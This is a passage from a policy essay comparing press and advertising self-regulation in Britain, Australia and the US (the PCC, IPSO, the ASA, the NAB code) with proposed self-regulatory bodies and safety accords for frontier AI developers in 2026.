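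The government never created the tribunal. Lord Wakeham, who by his own account had chaired the committee that rejected Calcutt's proposal, became the PCC's chairman in 1995.

### How the Press Complaints Commission worked

On paper, the PCC was more independent of the industry it regulated than the Takeover Panel is. From 2003, ten of its seventeen members came from outside the press. Several outside members testified that they argued freely with the editors and that the editors were often the first to condemn a serious breach.

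Publishers nevertheless controlled the commission's funding, leadership and rules. The Leveson Inquiry's *The Press Complaints Commission and its effectiveness* describes how a board of senior industry figures, the Press Standards Board of Finance, set the PCC's budget and appointed its chair. A separate committee, made up entirely of serving editors and executives, wrote the code. Nobody on that committee represented the people newspapers wrote about, whereas the Takeover Panel's rule-writers include fund managers, whose clients the rules protect.

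The PCC had 16 staff, and a review by its own director in 2010 called it "considerably underfunded". The finance board replied that it had never refused a request for more money. But Roy Greenslade, a journalism professor, told the inquiry that the publishers did not need to interfere in particular cases, because the PCC's leaders knew who funded it.

Membership of the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) was voluntary, and a newspaper that left could carry on its business, unlike a stockbroker expelled from the Stock Exchange. The satirical magazine *Private Eye* never joined. Northern & Shell, which owned the *Express* and *Star* newspapers, left in January 2011 by refusing to pay its share. Its executives said the PCC was a club run for other publishers. They also resented Sir Christopher Meyer, an earlier PCC chairman, for publicly criticising the *Daily Express* editor over stories about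 Madeleine McCann, a missing British child. Baroness Buscombe, who chaired the PCC from 2009, testified that three editors had threatened to leave after rulings against them, though the editors disputed this.

The PCC's staff investigated complaints by writing to the newspaper, usually to its lawyers or managing editor, and asking for its account. They could not demand documents or sworn evidence, and a newspaper that misled them faced no penalty. The PCC never used its power to hold hearings and seldom used its power to act without a complaint from the person affected. Groups representing Travellers, for instance, could not get redress for hostile coverage of Travellers in general.

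Some people whom newspapers had mistreated told the Leveson Inquiry that they had not complained to the Press Complaints Commission because they feared the papers would retaliate. Rival newspapers had little reason to complain on their behalf, since a stricter reading of the code would bind them too. In a takeover, by contrast, the losing bidder has money, lawyers and a strong motive to complain.

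The inquiry also thought it was not enough for an editor to leave the room when the PCC discussed his paper, because his ruling on a competitor could become a precedent for the next complaint about his own paper. It contrasted this with medicine, where a surgeon from Newcastle can judge a surgeon from London he has never met. Britain had only a dozen or so national editors, who generally knew each other well, and there are even fewer frontier AI developers.

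The PCC could make a newspaper print a critical ruling, write to its editor, or refer the editor to the publisher, but it could not fine anyone. Meyer insisted that editors hated admitting mistakes in print, but the inquiry found no evidence that the sanctions had a lasting effect on newspapers' behaviour. The Takeover Panel does not impose fines either, but it can cold-shoulder offenders, and the PCC had no equivalent sanction.

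The PCC did some things well. Its service was free, its staff ran a 24-hour helpline, and most people whose complaints it mediated were satisfied. After Madeleine McCann's father asked it for help, photographers soon stopped taking pictures of his younger children. Buscombe said the staff could sometimes stop a story or picture from being published within hours or even minutes. The PCC therefore had much of the speed and informality that practitioners praise in the Takeover Panel. These qualities helped when an editor was willing to cooperate but were of little use against one who had something serious to hide.

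In November 2003 the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, warned Christopher Meyer, chairman of the Press Complaints Commission (PCC), of evidence that newspapers were buying illegally obtained personal information on a large scale. Meyer wanted proof against particular journalists before acting. After 16 months the PCC produced three pages of guidance, mostly about journalists' exemptions from the law. It later campaigned against prison sentences for the offence. The Leveson Inquiry found that the PCC often lobbied for the industry but rarely for the people newspapers had wronged.

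### The phone-hacking inquiries

In January 2007 a court jailed Clive Goodman, royal editor of the *News of the World*, and Glenn Mulcaire, a private investigator, for intercepting voicemail messages. The PCC then asked the paper's new editor, Colin Myler, how he would prevent this from happening again. Myler, who had arrived from New York only weeks earlier, told the PCC that just one journalist had been involved. The PCC did not question Andy Coulson, who had edited the paper when the crimes took place, on the grounds that he had resigned and no longer answered to it.

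That May, it reported finding no evidence of a conspiracy beyond Goodman and Mulcaire. In November Meyer wrote to the chairman of the finance board that the report had gone down well, "effectively killing the case as an issue in Westminster and Whitehall".

On 9 July 2009 *The Guardian* reported that the *News of the World*'s publisher had paid £1 million to settle other hacking cases quietly. The PCC opened a second inquiry to find out whether the paper had misled it in 2007 and whether hacking was continuing. It now had several reasons to doubt that Goodman had acted alone:

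- an email headed "for Neville" contained a transcript of hacked messages, although Goodman's first name was Clive;
- the publisher had paid an unusually large settlement to Gordon Taylor, who ran the footballers' union;
- the judge who sentenced Mulcaire had referred to his dealings with other people at the publisher;
- Taylor's lawyer, who had spoken to a police officer about the case, put the number of victims at up to 6,000.

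Senior police officers, however, had said publicly that there were only a handful of victims. The PCC wrote to Myler twice. It had no power to demand documents, but it did not ask for any, and it accepted his answer that the paper's own searches had found nothing more.

On 9 November 2009, the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) announced that it had found no evidence that the *News of the World* had materially misled it (*PCC report on phone message tapping allegations published*, 2009). The report added that *The Guardian*'s stories "did not quite live up to the dramatic billing they were initially given". *The Guardian*'s editor resigned from the code committee in protest.

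In July 2011 *The Guardian* revealed that the *News of the World* had hacked the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. By then the PCC could no longer defend its finding, and on 6 July it withdrew the report, twenty months after publishing it. Two days later the Prime Minister, David Cameron, said that the PCC had failed. Buscombe later told the inquiry that she had been "clearly misled" and had never been comfortable putting her name to the report, according to Cooper (2012), in *Buscombe "regrets" PCC phone hacking report*.

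Buscombe also said that the PCC would have looked useless if it had done nothing. The Leveson Inquiry thought the PCC should have admitted that it could not establish the truth. Both PCC reports reduced the pressure for a proper investigation, and Cameron testified that he had relied on them in part when he decided to employ Coulson. An AI panel could do similar damage if it declared a model safe based on the developer's answers, because ministers might then see no need to investigate.

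### Leveson's design and section 40

Lord Justice Leveson's inquiry, which Cameron had set up, reported on 29 November 2012. Three days earlier, publishers had told Leveson that most of the industry would now sign binding contracts with a new self-regulator. In *Lord Justice Leveson's statement on the publication of his report*, Leveson (2012) accepted that this would improve on the PCC but said it did "not come close" to independent regulation.

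His own design still left publishers to create and pay for a regulator, which had to be independent of both politicians and the industry. A separate recognition body, established by law, would check that the regulator met set standards, so the state would assess the regulator and leave it to assess the newspapers. The political scientist John Street explains that publishers who joined would have access to an arbitration scheme that limited their legal costs.

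Cameron welcomed the main findings but was concerned about using statute, according to *Recommends an independent regulator underpinned by statute*, a summary by the media barristers' chambers 5RB. After cross-party talks, politicians established the recognition body, the Press Recognition Panel, by Royal Charter (a formal grant in the monarch's name) instead of an Act of Parliament. The costs incentive still needed an Act, and became section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013.

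Suppose a businessman sues a newspaper for libel, each side spends £200,000 on lawyers, and the newspaper wins. Normally the businessman would have to pay most of the newspaper's costs as well as his own. Under section 40, a newspaper outside a recognised regulator would generally have had to pay both sides' costs, £400,000, even though it won. A judge could have made an exception where this would be unjust. A newspaper inside a recognised regulator would generally not have had to pay the businessman's costs even if it lost, because he could have used the regulator's cheap arbitration scheme instead.

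This incentive was powerful but harsh. A small local paper that had reported accurately could have won its case and still gone bankrupt from the costs. But section 40 could take effect only if a minister ordered it, and none did. The government's *Media Bill supporting documents* gave as the reason that it could have a "chilling effect" on press freedom. The News Media Association, the publishers' trade body, lobbied MPs for repeal in *Media Bill* (2024), a briefing for a Commons debate that January. The *Media Act 2024* removed section 40 with effect from 24 July 2024. The section had been enacted eleven years earlier and, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted, was still not in force when Parliament passed the repeal.

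Ponsford reported in *Media Bill passed protecting public service broadcasters and repealing Section 40* that the threat of government-backed press regulation had lifted. The threat had never produced the regulator that Leveson wanted the large publishers to join.

### IPSO's record

Most of the large publishers set up the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) in 2014 and declined to seek recognition for it. *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times* stayed out and handled complaints themselves. *Why Have the Leveson Inquiry’s Recommendations not Been Implemented in Full?* (Street, Harker and Cross) describes the outcome as a choice between in-house regulation and a modified Press Complaints Commission. Another regulator, Impress, obtained recognition in 2016, but its members are mostly small local and online publications.

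Unlike the PCC, IPSO can investigate a paper's general standards and impose fines of up to £1 million under its contracts with publishers. It has never done either, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026). IPSO can require a newspaper to print a correction but not to apologise.

In 2023 IPSO recorded 7,876 complaints, investigated 364 of them and upheld 52. In 2024 it recorded 6,524, investigated 307 and upheld 43. For 2025 IPSO counted 555 investigations and resolved more than two-thirds of them in the public's favour, according to *IPSO Annual Report*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk. The Press Recognition Panel replied that 191 of the 555 belonged to a category that earlier years' figures had left out, so the comparable number was 364, the same as in 2023. IPSO upheld 53 complaints in 2025. Even counting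 every settlement, complainants got a favourable result in less than 4 per cent of the complaints IPSO recorded.

That last percentage is weaker evidence than it appears, because complaining is free and many complaints are about matters the code does not cover. IPSO upholds about one in seven of the complaints it investigates, and others end in a settlement that may satisfy the complainant.

It is harder to defend IPSO's record of no standards investigations in twelve years. In *Untrusted and unaccountable*, Sparkes and Chivers (2026), two campaigners for press reform, blame this on the threshold. They say an investigation should require breaches to be serious or systemic, but the publishers behind IPSO require them to be both. They argue that some papers' breaches have met even that test.

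IPSO prefers to handle problems informally. In 2024 the *Jewish Chronicle* published a series of articles about the war in Gaza by a freelance journalist, then removed them and apologised after others raised concerns. IPSO looked into the matter, decided that the paper had responded decisively, and worked with it during the first half of 2025, according to Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025*. This was arguably a sensible way to treat a paper that had already admitted its mistake. The Takeover Panel also settles most matters by talking to people, but those people know that it once pursued a case for more than a decade. No editor has seen IPSO do anything similar.

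In IPSO's *10 years of regulated journalism*, its chair, Lord Faulks, says that it has applied the code consistently and met the challenge Leveson set. IPSO's *Annual Report 2024* adds that confidence in its judgment has grown over the decade. The Press Recognition Panel calls IPSO a "de facto trade body". Both sides have a stake, since Faulks is defending his own organisation and the Panel has little to do while the large publishers ignore it. Still, IPSO has powers it has never tested. Without a standards investigation, nobody outside a newspaper can know how much IPSO's complaints figures miss, and there was no sign of phone hacking in the PCC's figures.

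### Why press freedom makes statute hazardous

Publishers have a better argument against statutory regulation than most industries do. One job of newspapers is to expose wrongdoing by ministers, and a minister with power over their regulator might use it to punish or prevent hostile coverage. Even an unused power could make an editor hesitate before running a story. England stopped licensing the press in 1695. Lord Black, a former director of the PCC, called section 40 the first attempt since then to "hold a gun to the head" of a free press (Guy Black).

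The 1949 Royal Commission criticised newspapers severely but accepted a version of this argument, and Cameron wanted the PCC's successor to be independent of both government and the press. Leveson wanted the same, but he thought it simplistic to equate liberty with self-regulation. British broadcasters employ many journalists who investigate ministers, even though a statutory regulator, Ofcom, writes and enforces the broadcasters' code. Leveson's recognition body would have had no say over what any newspaper printed.

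The argument is much weaker outside journalism. Giving the Takeover Panel legal powers in 2006 did not threaten public debate, because a company bidding for a rival is not holding the government to account. Requiring AI developers to protect their models from theft, or to test whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon, would not threaten it either. A rule about what a model may tell people about politics would raise much the same objection as a statutory press code, but a panel's statute could leave that subject out.

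### Threats that nobody carried out

Hacked Off, which campaigns for victims of press abuse, described the history of press self-regulation since 1953 as a succession of wasted "last chances" in a statement published by Press Gazette as *From the Royal Commission to Leveson* (2012). The Leveson Inquiry identified a similar cycle in which a scandal led to an inquiry, the industry made limited reforms, politicians lost interest, and standards slipped until the next scandal.

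Harker, Street and Cross (2016), in *‘Moving in concentric circles’*, think this account is too simple. They found that the inquiries before 1980 were more about newspaper ownership than journalists' behaviour. They also place more of the responsibility on governments. In July 1946, before the first Royal Commission was set up, the Deputy Prime Minister, Herbert Morrison, assured the Cabinet that he did not expect it to lead to legislation. He thought publicity alone would end undesirable practices. On this view, ministers often used inquiries to deflect demands for reforms they did not want to carry out.

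Other historians give fear a larger role. O'Malley argues that self-regulation failed mainly because proprietors paid for and controlled it, and that politicians would not legislate for fear of making enemies of them. The two explanations are compatible, because a minister who fears newspapers has good reason to appoint an inquiry and wait. Harker and colleagues list eleven private members' bills on privacy or the press between 1952 and 1997, including five for a right of reply, and Parliament passed none of them.

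A threat to legislate can work without being carried out. The City responded to the threats of 1968 by strengthening the Takeover Panel, so ministers had less reason to act. The newspapers conceded only enough to avert each threat. In 1953 they set up a council with no members from outside the press, and in 1991 a commission with no power to demand documents.

The turning point was probably 1993, when the government did not legislate even though its own reviewer had found that the press had failed the test it was set. Kershaw argues that firms in the City regulated themselves partly because they expected a law if they didn't. If the same is true of the press, 1993 weakened that motive by giving publishers good reason to expect no law. After Leveson, most publishers accepted the risk of section 40 instead of joining a recognised regulator, and section 40 was never brought into force.

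A government that asked AI developers to regulate themselves could easily repeat this mistake. Section 40 shows that passing a law may not be enough if a minister must later decide to bring it into force, when the industry is lobbying hard and the original scandal has faded. Parliament could instead write the legal powers in advance and have them take effect on a fixed date unless an independent reviewer certified that the developers' own panel was working.

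## Which advertising self-regulators failed and which survived

British advertisers, unlike British newspapers, built a self-regulatory body that has lasted. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) has judged adverts since 1962 and now has legal backing. Two large advertising codes elsewhere collapsed, one in the United States after a court ruling in 1982 and one in Australia in 1996. Competition law played a part in both collapses because the codes belonged to competing media companies that had agreed on how to sell advertising space.

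### Australia's Advertising Standards Council

Australia's Council seemed well designed. It opened in 1974 with a former judge as chair, five public members and five industry members, and media companies promised to enforce its decisions. It was also willing to upset the industry. In 1980 it ruled that Paul Hogan's adverts for Winfield cigarettes broke a rule against appealing to children, though the case reportedly took 18 months.

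The Advertising Standards Council owed its existence to a separate financial arrangement, according to *Irk, eeek, oh! & really* (2015), a history by the Advertising Standards Bureau, which replaced it. The Media Council of Australia, which represented almost all the country's press, radio and television companies, accredited advertising agencies. An accredited agency could pay for space about two months late and collect a commission from the media company. The scheme capped this commission at 10 per cent for commercial television and city newspapers. Robert Koltai, a lawyer for Colgate-Palmolive who later sat on the Advertising Standards Council, complained that even a very large advertiser could not buy space directly.

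A 1974 law prohibited arrangements like this unless the competition authorities found that the public benefit outweighed the harm to competition. The media companies offered the new complaints system as the public benefit, and the authorities accepted it.

In 1995 the Trade Practices Commission reversed its position on accreditation. It found that the agency business had changed and that the codes no longer justified accreditation because they now operated separately from it. The advertisers' association supported the Commission, while the media companies and agencies appealed and lost in July 1996. The following month the Commission's successor announced a review of the codes as well. On 27 September, without waiting for the result, the Media Council said it would scrap the codes, and the Advertising Standards Council closed at the end of December.

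The competition authorities had therefore ended the accreditation scheme but not the codes. Paul Toose, the Council's last chairman, was given an hour's notice of the decision. He concluded that the media companies had supported the codes "only as long as its members had the commercial benefits of accreditation". The Media Leader, a trade publication, blamed a lack of funding and bitter disputes between advertisers and consumer groups. Both problems were real, and Toose had complained about money since 1990. The Council had survived poor funding for years, but it lasted only a few months once its main sponsor had nothing to gain from it.

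Koltai, who had led the campaign against accreditation, also organised the replacement. The Advertising Standards Board began hearing complaints in January 1998, with no industry members and a levy of $350 on every $1 million of advertising. It had a narrower job than the old Council, which had also judged whether adverts were misleading.

### The American broadcasters' code

The National Association of Broadcasters, the American industry's trade association, had run a television code since 1952. By 1978 about 65 per cent of commercial stations subscribed, and they accounted for an estimated 85 per cent of viewing. A station that broke the code could lose the right to display a seal of good practice.

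The Justice Department sued in June 1979 over three sets of advertising rules. The first limited commercial time, for instance to nine and a half minutes an hour in prime time on network-affiliated stations. The second limited how often a station could interrupt a programme and how many commercials it could show in a row. The third banned advertising two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds.

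Only the last of these rules lost in court. Under the code, a small food company that wanted to advertise its soup and its new sauce together in 30 seconds would have had to buy 60 seconds, which could cost over $100,000 more on a popular programme. Greene (1982), in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*, held that it was automatically illegal for competing broadcasters to agree on a rule that artificially increased demand for advertising time. He left the limits on advertising time and interruptions for a trial, because broadcasting hours are finite and the code might not have affected prices much.

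The association argued that the code was voluntary, but Judge Greene found that the association monitored stations and that its own officials had boasted about the effect of threatening to expel them. It also argued that the code protected viewers from too many commercials. Greene replied that this would not matter even if it were true, because Congress had decided that competition served the public interest and only Congress could make exceptions.

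In July 1982 the association settled without a trial, agreeing to drop all three sets of rules. Action for Children's Television, a campaign group, asked the court to save the limits on advertising to children. The judge sympathised but refused in his November opinion approving the settlement, *United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters* (1982). He pointed out that each station could still limit its own commercials and that the Federal Communications Commission, the public regulator, could probably act.

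According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982), the settlement left the code's many other provisions alone. The association nevertheless gave up the whole code soon afterwards. The Australian industry also abandoned the rest of its system after the law removed one part.

### How the ASA works

Britain's system also began under the threat of legislation. In 1961 advertisers, agencies and media companies formed the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) to write a code, and the next year CAP set up the ASA to supervise it. An official committee on consumer protection had been considering an American-style public regulator, but decided against one on condition that the voluntary scheme worked. In 1974 the head of the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), the consumer protection agency of the time, complained that the scheme was little known and did not deal with misleading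 adverts. The industry responded with a levy to fund the scheme properly, according to the ASA's own history.

The levy is 0.1 per cent of spending on advertising space, so an advertiser that spends £1,000 on poster space pays £1. The agency that books the space adds the charge to the advertiser's bill and passes the money to a separate finance board. According to the ASA's *Our funding*, neither the ASA nor the board knows which advertisers pay. An advertiser can refuse to pay, but the ASA will still judge its adverts. By contrast, when Northern & Shell stopped paying for the Press Complaints Commission, it also escaped the Commission's rulings.

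The industry writes the rules but does not apply them. The ASA's Council decides whether an advert has broken the code. It has a chair and 12 members, two-thirds of them from outside the industry. The trade bodies that belong to CAP do not see individual cases, according to CAP's *Compliance Procedures*. At the Takeover Panel, by contrast, practitioners both write the rules and hear the disputes.

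The ASA cannot fine anyone. It publishes its rulings and expects the advertiser to change or withdraw the advert. If the advertiser refuses, the ASA can alert media owners, who can deny the advertiser space. Search engines can also take down its paid adverts. These companies are gatekeepers, like the banks in a cold-shouldering, but the banks have a duty imposed by their state regulator, while the media owners mostly act by agreement.

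The ASA gained a legal backstop for misleading non-broadcast adverts in 1988, when new regulations let it refer persistent offenders to the OFT, which could go to court. Trading Standards, the consumer protection service, took over the OFT's role in 2013. The underlying law has changed twice since 1988, most recently in April 2025. The authorities normally let the ASA deal with a problem before enforcing the law themselves, according to the ASA's *Self-regulation and co-regulation*.

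Broadcast advertising has a different backstop, the communications regulator Ofcom. In November 2004 Ofcom contracted out the daily regulation of television and radio adverts to the ASA. Ofcom kept final legal responsibility and must approve major changes to the broadcast code. The ASA can refer a broadcaster to Ofcom, which can fine it or revoke its licence. That gives broadcasters a strong reason to comply, and most television and radio adverts are checked before they air.

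### Ryanair's fifteen months

Ryanair, the budget airline, was an awkward test of the 1988 backstop. In April 2008 the ASA said Ryanair had broken its rules seven times in two years, according to The Irish Times' *Ryanair referred to OFT over adverts*. The airline had repeatedly refused to say how many seats were available in a "£10 seat offer", and the ASA objected to adverts that left out taxes from prices or omitted restrictions on travel dates.

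On 4 April, Ryanair accused the ASA of bias and "factually untrue rulings" in an announcement to investors, *Refers ASA to UK OFT* (2008). The ASA formally referred Ryanair to the OFT five days later.

On 3 July 2009 the OFT reported that Ryanair had agreed to explain its price guarantees and to make the links to extra charges and conditions more prominent on its website. The law firm CMS, in *OFT publishes the results of its investigation into Ryanair's advertising practices*, found no sign of a penalty and thought most of the promises only committed Ryanair to what any advertiser already had to do. But the promises covered the airline's website, which was then outside the ASA's remit. Taylor reported in *Travellers still face price confusion* that the ASA said it was happy with the outcome.

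The referral may have weakened supervision while it lasted. According to a repost of Marketing Magazine's *OFT investigation halts Ryanair ad complaints*, the ASA passed 121 further complaints about Ryanair to the OFT, which filed them without dealing with them. A lawyer quoted in the article said this had "insulated" the airline. In July 2010, a year after the settlement, the ASA ruled against Ryanair again for advertising £10 fares to Gothenburg and Düsseldorf that were available only on certain dates (MoneySavingExpert, *Ryanair wrists slapped over misleading ad*, 2010).

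When a self-regulator relies on another agency as its backstop, enforcement can move only as quickly as that agency does. The ASA's *Trading Standards referrals* makes clear that Trading Standards also decides for itself whether to act. The Takeover Panel avoids this problem because it can go to court itself.

### Late rulings and light penalties

An airline may advertise a seat sale for only a week or two. If the ASA takes longer than that to investigate a complaint, its ruling can stop the airline from repeating the advert but cannot help customers who have already booked. Noel Josephides, who ran a holiday company, made this point about the OFT in Travel Weekly's *OFT welcomes Ryanair compliance with fare rules*, saying that the companies had "made their money" by the time it acted.

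The ASA has responded by looking for bad adverts without waiting for complaints. This work took 5 per cent of its regulatory resources in 2012 and 45 per cent by the end of 2025, according to the law firm RPC's summary, *ASA & CAP 2025 Annual Report*. In 2025 the ASA's software scanned nearly 60 million online adverts, and companies amended or removed 22,383 adverts as a result of all the ASA's work, according to the *ASA & CAP Annual Report 2025*. These figures do not show how many people had already seen the adverts.

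Critics also think the penalties are too weak. DWF's *ASA rulings round up 8 May 2024* (2024) describes bad publicity as the ASA's main sanction, and *Ryanair in the docks before the OFT* (Montes, 2009) reported that many advertisers considered it "without teeth". Publicity hurts a bank or a supermarket more than an airline that welcomes controversy or a little-known online seller. The ASA replies that the great majority of advertisers cooperate and that its surveys regularly find more than 97 per cent of adverts within the rules. That is a good record, but it could still leave nearly 30,000 adverts in every million breaking the rules.

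The ASA's coverage also has gaps. Solicitors Journal's *Regulator in the firing line* describes a complaint that the ASA had misled the public by claiming to regulate "all media". The ASA had earlier declined to consider environmental claims on hoardings at a football match and on a billboard in an airline's space at an airport.

### Alcohol and junk food

An average across all adverts can also hide problems with particular products. Jonathan Noel, Thomas Babor and Katherine Robaina reviewed research on the alcohol industry's marketing codes in the journal *Addiction* in 2017 and concluded that breaches of the content rules were very common in some media and that the codes did not adequately protect young people. Their review covered many countries, so its findings may not apply to the ASA. Researchers may also read a vague rule, such as a ban on suggesting that drink makes people popular,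 more strictly than a regulator would. Still, advertisers have an incentive to read such a rule loosely, and the companies that pay for a code have little reason to tighten it.

The British government stopped relying on industry codes alone to restrict junk food advertising. The codes already kept adverts for food high in fat, salt or sugar out of children's media, but children also watch programmes made for adults. Parliament passed tighter restrictions in 2022, which took effect on 5 January 2026 after several delays. They ban television adverts for less healthy food and drink before 9 pm and paid online adverts for them at any time. Smaller companies are exempt, as are adverts that promote a brand without showing a particular product.

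Ministers kept the ASA, however. It polices the new limits under an agreement with Ofcom, which pays it for some of the work. Parliament decided how much advertising the industry had to give up, which was the decision the industry was least likely to make against its own interests, and left the daily judgments to a body that already knew how to make them. AI legislation could divide the work similarly, with Parliament deciding how much risk is acceptable and a panel applying that decision to particular models.

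### Why the ASA lasted

Australia's Council had independent members and cooperative media owners, as the ASA does, so these features cannot explain why the ASA survived. The Australian media companies supported their code to keep a commercial privilege, and they lost interest when the privilege ended. The ASA gives British advertisers no such privilege, but it makes the public more likely to believe their adverts, gives them some protection from rivals' false claims, and offers a cheaper alternative to the courts. A competition authority cannot take away these benefits by cancelling a side arrangement.

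The ASA also has a recognised place in British law. The American broadcasters had some official approval, including favourable comments from the Federal Communications Commission on their limits on advertising time, but Congress had never exempted their code from antitrust law. American AI developers who agreed on common limits would also need to consider antitrust law. Legal backing may matter less for a self-regulator's survival than for its handling of difficult cases, since the ASA lasted 26 years without any. Australia's replacement board was still funded by a voluntary levy in 2015, but it had left misleading claims to others.

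The ASA's funding is now its weak point. Online advertising accounts for about three-quarters of British advertising spending, and many smaller advertisers buy it directly from the platforms, so no agency collects the levy. In 2025 the ASA spent £12.7 million and made a small loss, according to its *2025 Financial Report*. Digital platforms gave it just over £1 million, about 8 per cent of its income, through a European association, and some also paid the finance board directly.

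In 2026 the finance board set up a taskforce to find a permanent way to fund the ASA, with Google and Meta providing interim money, according to Decision Marketing's *Tech giants cough up as ASA seeks funding overhaul*. Stephen Woodford, the head of the Advertising Association, welcomed their "substantial" support in *The ASA is vital to the success of the advertising industry* and wants a settlement that will last ten years. The platforms could collect the levy from their own advertisers, which would again spread the cost among thousands of companies. Until a settlement is reached, the ASA depends for part of its funding on a few very large companies, and it knows who they are and needs their help to take adverts down.

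## Self-regulatory bodies proposed for frontier AI and the legal objections to them

American AI developers have promised the White House that they will police themselves, and the promise has even less legal force than IPSO's contracts with newspapers. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

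### Promises without penalties

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of checks that each signatory should set up. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they do not break into other people's systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives all their reports. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards.

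The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met Trump's AI task force. The task force had adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who once ran the SEC. Each company is to form its safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. According to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post), each company will also "aim to" have its board committee meet by the January date.

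Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards are also due a month after the auditors, so an auditor who starts in December may at first have few standards to audit against.

Nobody faces a penalty for missing a date. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump still opposes federal AI legislation, and Congress cannot agree on any. The accord mentions that laws might follow, and the people involved disagree about whether they should. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled, according to Basu (2026)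 in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

City of London banks submitted to the Takeover Panel in 1969 partly because ministers were clearly ready to legislate. American AI developers face a much weaker threat of legislation from Congress. The dates still give outsiders something to check. On 1 January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is, and a company like Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, would find it awkward to refuse.

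### The improvised controls on Fable 5

The accord followed a summer in which officials restricted frontier models without a settled procedure. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic temporarily disabled both models. OpenAI then made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its next model. Both companies said the government's demands were disproportionate to the safety problems officials had identified, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*. Thomas writes that informal negotiations ended both restrictions.

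The government had acted quickly, but it used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods out of foreign hands. They gave Anthropic no published safety test to pass and no panel of experts to persuade. The title of Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* refers to this gap.

Officials met the leading developers at the White House in early August to clear up the confusion. They kept the resulting rulebook private (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), and smaller developers were unhappy about it. By then several people had proposed a standing body that would publish its rules.

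### Thomas's supervised body

Mark Thomas has proposed the most detailed design. He first suggested a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) modelled on FINRA in April 2026, before the trouble over Fable 5, and added the institutional details in July. Every developer above his computing threshold would have to join. A government supervisor could also designate a company individually if it had clearly organised its business to stay below the threshold.

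The board matters most to Thomas, because it approves the rules and decides disputed cases. In his April version, each developer had its own seat. By July he had decided that this would make the board too large and let a single firm push for rules that suited it, so he proposed that members jointly elect their representatives. Independent governors would outnumber these representatives by two or three.

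An independent candidate would need votes from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. On a board with seven industry governors and nine independents, that means at least four votes from the first group and five from the second. The supervisor could veto the winner. These rules make it hard for either side to pack the board with allies, but they also let either side keep a seat empty indefinitely, and Thomas does not explain how to break a deadlock.

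Thomas expects that an SRO left alone would write one adequate set of rules and stop. Thomas's proposed supervisor could therefore demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write it if the SRO's response was inadequate. The supervisor would already have this power and its officials would only have to be willing to use it, whereas each threat against Britain's newspapers required a new political decision.

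The SRO's staff would audit each developer's work from the choice of training data onwards and test models used only in-house, while the supervisor would keep the power to impose long suspensions and large fines. Thomas has also changed his funding proposal. In April he wanted developers to pay fees, but in July he proposed a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass it on to all their customers. Like the ASA's levy on advertising, this would prevent any single developer from cutting off its regulator's funding.

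The supervisor may be the weak part of the design. Thomas would build it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department that already tests models. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that the centre's director had resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had worked for Anthropic, so it might also find it hard to accept a panel full of people who have worked at leading developers.

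### Google, Hassabis and the Treasury

On 25 June Google proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. It would operate under a federal agency, with both independent and industry governors, and would set safety standards, review developers' procedures and oversee audits before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. The article suggests that Google is also helping to decide what counts as an AI problem.

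Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* cites four precedents: FINRA, the body that sets reliability standards for North America's electricity grid, the state bar associations and the American Medical Association. A brokerage must join FINRA to trade, but a doctor can practise without joining the American Medical Association. Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, described the audits that FARO would verify as "independent, voluntary" (Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*), which makes the proposal, at least at the start, closer to the American Medical Association than to FINRA.

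Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a personal proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. Under it, a standards body would decide which models count as frontier models by their scores on a set of tests, which it might revise every quarter. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would provide most of its funding. Developers would at first share models voluntarily "up to 30 days before release", which, read literally, would let them share a model only the day before. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

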